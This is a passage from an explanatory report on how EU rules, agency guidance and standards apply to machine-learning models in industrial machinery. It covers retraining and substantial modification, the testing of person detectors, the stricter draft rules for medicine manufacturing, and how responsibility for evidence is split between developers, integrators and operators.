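A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who expect firms to rush risky systems to market before the deadline.

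The exemption may also discourage providers from retraining industrial models as plants change over the years, because retraining could count as a significant design change and end the exemption. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether new training data alone counts as such a change.

### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Omnibus did not change that date, and a later Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms it. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers will at no point be able to choose between the two laws. Which one applies depends on whether a machine goes on the market before 20 January 2027.

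The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to involve an independent body in assessing safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The same applies to learned safety systems built into a machine. In a joint position paper hosted by IBF Solutions, industry groups asked for these assessment rules to be delayed by at least 24 months, but the Omnibus did not delay them.

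It is unclear which models count as "self-evolving". The term fits a model that keeps learning while it works. Most of the models in the inspection and robot studies learned once, in a laboratory, and then stayed fixed. Such a model does not change after its assessment, although its behaviour still comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. If these models fall outside the definition, a manufacturer might be able to put a person detector of this kind on the market without an independent assessment, provided that it met the ordinary rules for such devices.

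Machines with self-evolving control must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Manufacturers can meet the first requirement with limits outside the model, such as a controller that blocks any command beyond a set boundary. This requirement does not cover how well the model does its task inside that boundary.

Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP notes that no such standards exist yet for AI in machinery, but that the safety requirements apply in full. Once standards under the AI Act are available, manufacturers may use those until machinery standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards for now, and to consider the state of science and technology as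 well, to limit their liability.

A manufacturer may also need permission to test a high-risk model in a working plant before the model's assessment is complete. The Omnibus lets EU countries allow such tests for machinery, under a plan agreed with a national authority. Countries don't have to allow them, so whether a manufacturer can run a test may depend on where the plant is.

### Retraining after a conformity assessment

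A conformity assessment establishes that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on the market. The assessment covers a particular version of the model, and retraining at a site produces a different version.

The rules on modification concern changes made after a system has gone on the market or into service, so an integrator that fine-tunes a model before handing over a new robot cell can include the fine-tuned version in the cell's own assessment.

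Under the AI Act, a change such as retraining is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and anyone other than the provider who made the change becomes the provider. A waterworks that retrains a safety model itself could therefore take on the legal duties of the company that built it.

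In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a research series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, Schnurr (2026) examines several borderline cases. In one, a company periodically retrains a hiring model on its latest twelve months of applications. The task and the kind of data stay the same, but the model's accuracy for different groups of applicants may change. Schnurr treats the legal status of such updates as open and calls for the Commission's forthcoming guidelines to include criteria and worked examples.

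Routine retraining at a factory raises the same question. It might make a model that detects people near a robot better on the day shift but slightly worse at night. The model's average accuracy may then rise while the risk to night-shift workers grows.

Providers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning the retraining before the original assessment, since a change that the assessment covers is not a substantial modification. For a person detector, the plan might allow new images from the buyer's plant but no change of camera, and require each version to pass a fixed set of tests in both daylight and darkness. A supplier with 40 customers who each retrain four times a year would produce 160 versions annually. It could hardly operate without such a plan, but a weakness in the plan would affect all 40 plants.

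Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected, even in a full new assessment. This helps less after retraining a model than after replacing a motor, because retraining can change any of the model's answers.

Updating one model can also make others that depend on it perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to suggest drug doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider updates it as planned, and its estimates improve. But the other two now receive inputs unlike those in their own tests and may perform worse, though nobody has modified them. The same could happen in a factory if one supplier retrained the model that locates parts and another supplied the model that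 moves the robot towards them.

The Machinery Regulation uses a narrower test, under which an unplanned modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and therefore requires new protective measures. The testing company Nemko explains that whoever makes such a modification counts as the manufacturer and has to carry out a full conformity assessment.

| Change at a plant | Likely effect on the machine's assessment |
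|---|---|
| Retraining a model that looks for scratches | None, if a missed scratch endangers nobody |
| Retraining a person detector as its manufacturer planned | None, if the new version stays within the planned limits |
| Retraining it without a plan, after which it misses more people | Substantial modification if the cell now needs new protective measures |
| Replacing a light curtain with a camera and a learned model | Probably a substantial modification, because people's safety now depends on the model |

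The third case shows that the operator can't know its legal position without testing, because nobody can tell whether the risk has increased until someone has measured how many people the retrained detector misses.

### Guidance for operational technology

Outside these EU rules, operators mostly rely on voluntary guidance. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published principles, written with seven other agencies, for owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks. The principles cover operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Their disclaimer states that they impose no requirements.

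To guard against drift, the agencies recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs and setting safe operating bounds for equipment. The bounds should also help staff detect model changes that affect safety.

They recommend testing first on infrastructure built for the purpose, then on realistic equipment that is not in production. An operator should move the system into production, for further tests, only after enough testing on that equipment. This sequence resembles the staged approach at Yokkaichi.

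The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for going back to control without AI, for example when the model's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety, but they don't suggest any values. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, they set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". An operator would have to define "rare" as a number before testing a model against that requirement.

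The agencies are most sceptical about language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. The warning would apply to a chatbot that tells staff whether a tank is safe to open. It is less clear how the warning applies to a VLA model, which is usually built on a language model but produces movements. If separate safety functions protect people, they control whether the arm may move near a worker, and the VLA model just selects where to put a bag.

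The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. The Yokkaichi controller sets its valves without human approval, so it has more autonomy than they advise. The risk of escalation is a stronger reason to require approval when a process changes in seconds than when valves need adjusting every 15 minutes, but a person also has less time to approve changes in a fast process.

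### What ISO 10218-2 asks of integrators

ISO 10218-2:2025 applies more directly to integrators, the people who install robots. They have to assess the risks of the whole cell, including the gripper, the parts and the surrounding machines, because an otherwise safe arm can become dangerous when it holds a sharp part. At commissioning, they have to confirm that protective measures such as guards, emergency stops and speed limits work. They also have to give the operator the information needed to use and maintain the cell safely.

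The standard's scope covers robot cells in general and doesn't single out learned control. An integrator can design the guards and limits for every movement the arm can make, whatever the model commands, so the general scope matters less for safety than it might seem.

The approach becomes harder when people share the robot's workspace. An integrator who knows a scripted robot's path can check where the robot might trap a hand. A robot controlled by a VLA model may take a slightly different path each time, and retraining may introduce new paths, so the integrator has to check all the space the robot can reach or restrict that space.

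Following the standard protects people, but it doesn't establish that a robot does its job.

### A stricter model in medicine manufacturing

The EU's draft Annex 22 covers AI in medicine manufacturing, where inspectors check factories against good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. The European Commission opened it for public comment in July 2025. As a draft, it doesn't bind manufacturers, but it shows what a stricter regime could look like.

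For uses that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. It would rule out generative AI and language models for these uses. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller would not qualify because it retrained itself every day.

Before testing a model, the medicine manufacturer would have to describe the full range of inputs it expects, including common and rare variations, and divide them into relevant subgroups. For tablet inspection, the subgroups might be tablet colours, production lines or types of defect. The test data would have to cover the whole range, and staff would monitor whether the model's inputs still fall within it during production. These requirements are very close to an operating envelope with envelope checks, although the draft uses different terms.

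The most important difference from ordinary industrial practice is that a medicine manufacturer buying a finished model must have the records of its training, validation and testing available and review them. If the supplier refuses to share them, the manufacturer can't use the model for critical work.

Following these rules everywhere would be expensive. A bakery that uses a camera to reject burnt biscuits has little reason to document every subgroup of biscuit, because customers can see burnt biscuits for themselves. The case for the rules is stronger where nobody downstream can notice a defect, as with a contaminated vial. The ban on continued learning also means that staff must retrain and retest a model before it can adapt to a worn machine.

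### Evidence split between three firms

Suppose a developer has tested an inspection model in light down to 500 lux. The integrator installs lamps that provide 550 lux. Two years later, the operator replaces them with cheaper lamps that provide 440 lux. The developer knows the limit, the integrator knows how small the margin was, and only the operator knows about the new lamps. If the model is used to detect scratches, no EU product-safety rule requires any of them to combine this information.

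For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a provider and the suppliers of its models and components to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. When another firm becomes the provider by modifying such a system, the original provider has to share its documentation and tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The European Union spelled out the second duty in the Omnibus and made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

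Both duties have exceptions. An original provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A developer that releases a component under an open-source licence doesn't need a written agreement with the firms that use it, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A robot model that many firms download and fine-tune may or may not count as a general-purpose AI model.

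Machinery has a larger gap, because the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over leaves out several that divide responsibility.

| Evidence about a high-risk system | Duty under the AI Act | On the list for machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| Its accuracy, and conditions known to reduce it | Provider states them in the instructions | Yes |
| Failure modes known to the original provider | Original provider tells a new provider | No |
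| Performance after sale | Provider collects and analyses data | Yes |
| Performance at a particular plant | Operator monitors the system and reports risks | No |

The last two rows together leave a gap in monitoring. A machine builder will have to monitor how its model performs after sale, but much of the data it needs belongs to its customers, and the list includes no duty for them to monitor the model. The Commission could still address this when it writes the new requirements.

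Operators may also have good reasons not to share process data, which can reveal a recipe or how much a plant produces. CISA and its partners advise operators to control whether suppliers may train models on this data. Refusing protects the operator's secrets, but it also prevents the developer and its next customer from learning how the model fails at that site.

Contracts can close part of this gap. CISA and its partners recommend requiring suppliers to explain how their products use AI and to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can behave incorrectly. They also want the operator to control when AI features are switched off. A buyer could go further by making one firm responsible for keeping the operating envelope up to date and requiring the other two to report any change that might affect it. In the lamp example, the maintenance team would then have had to report the drop to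 440 lux before the line restarted.
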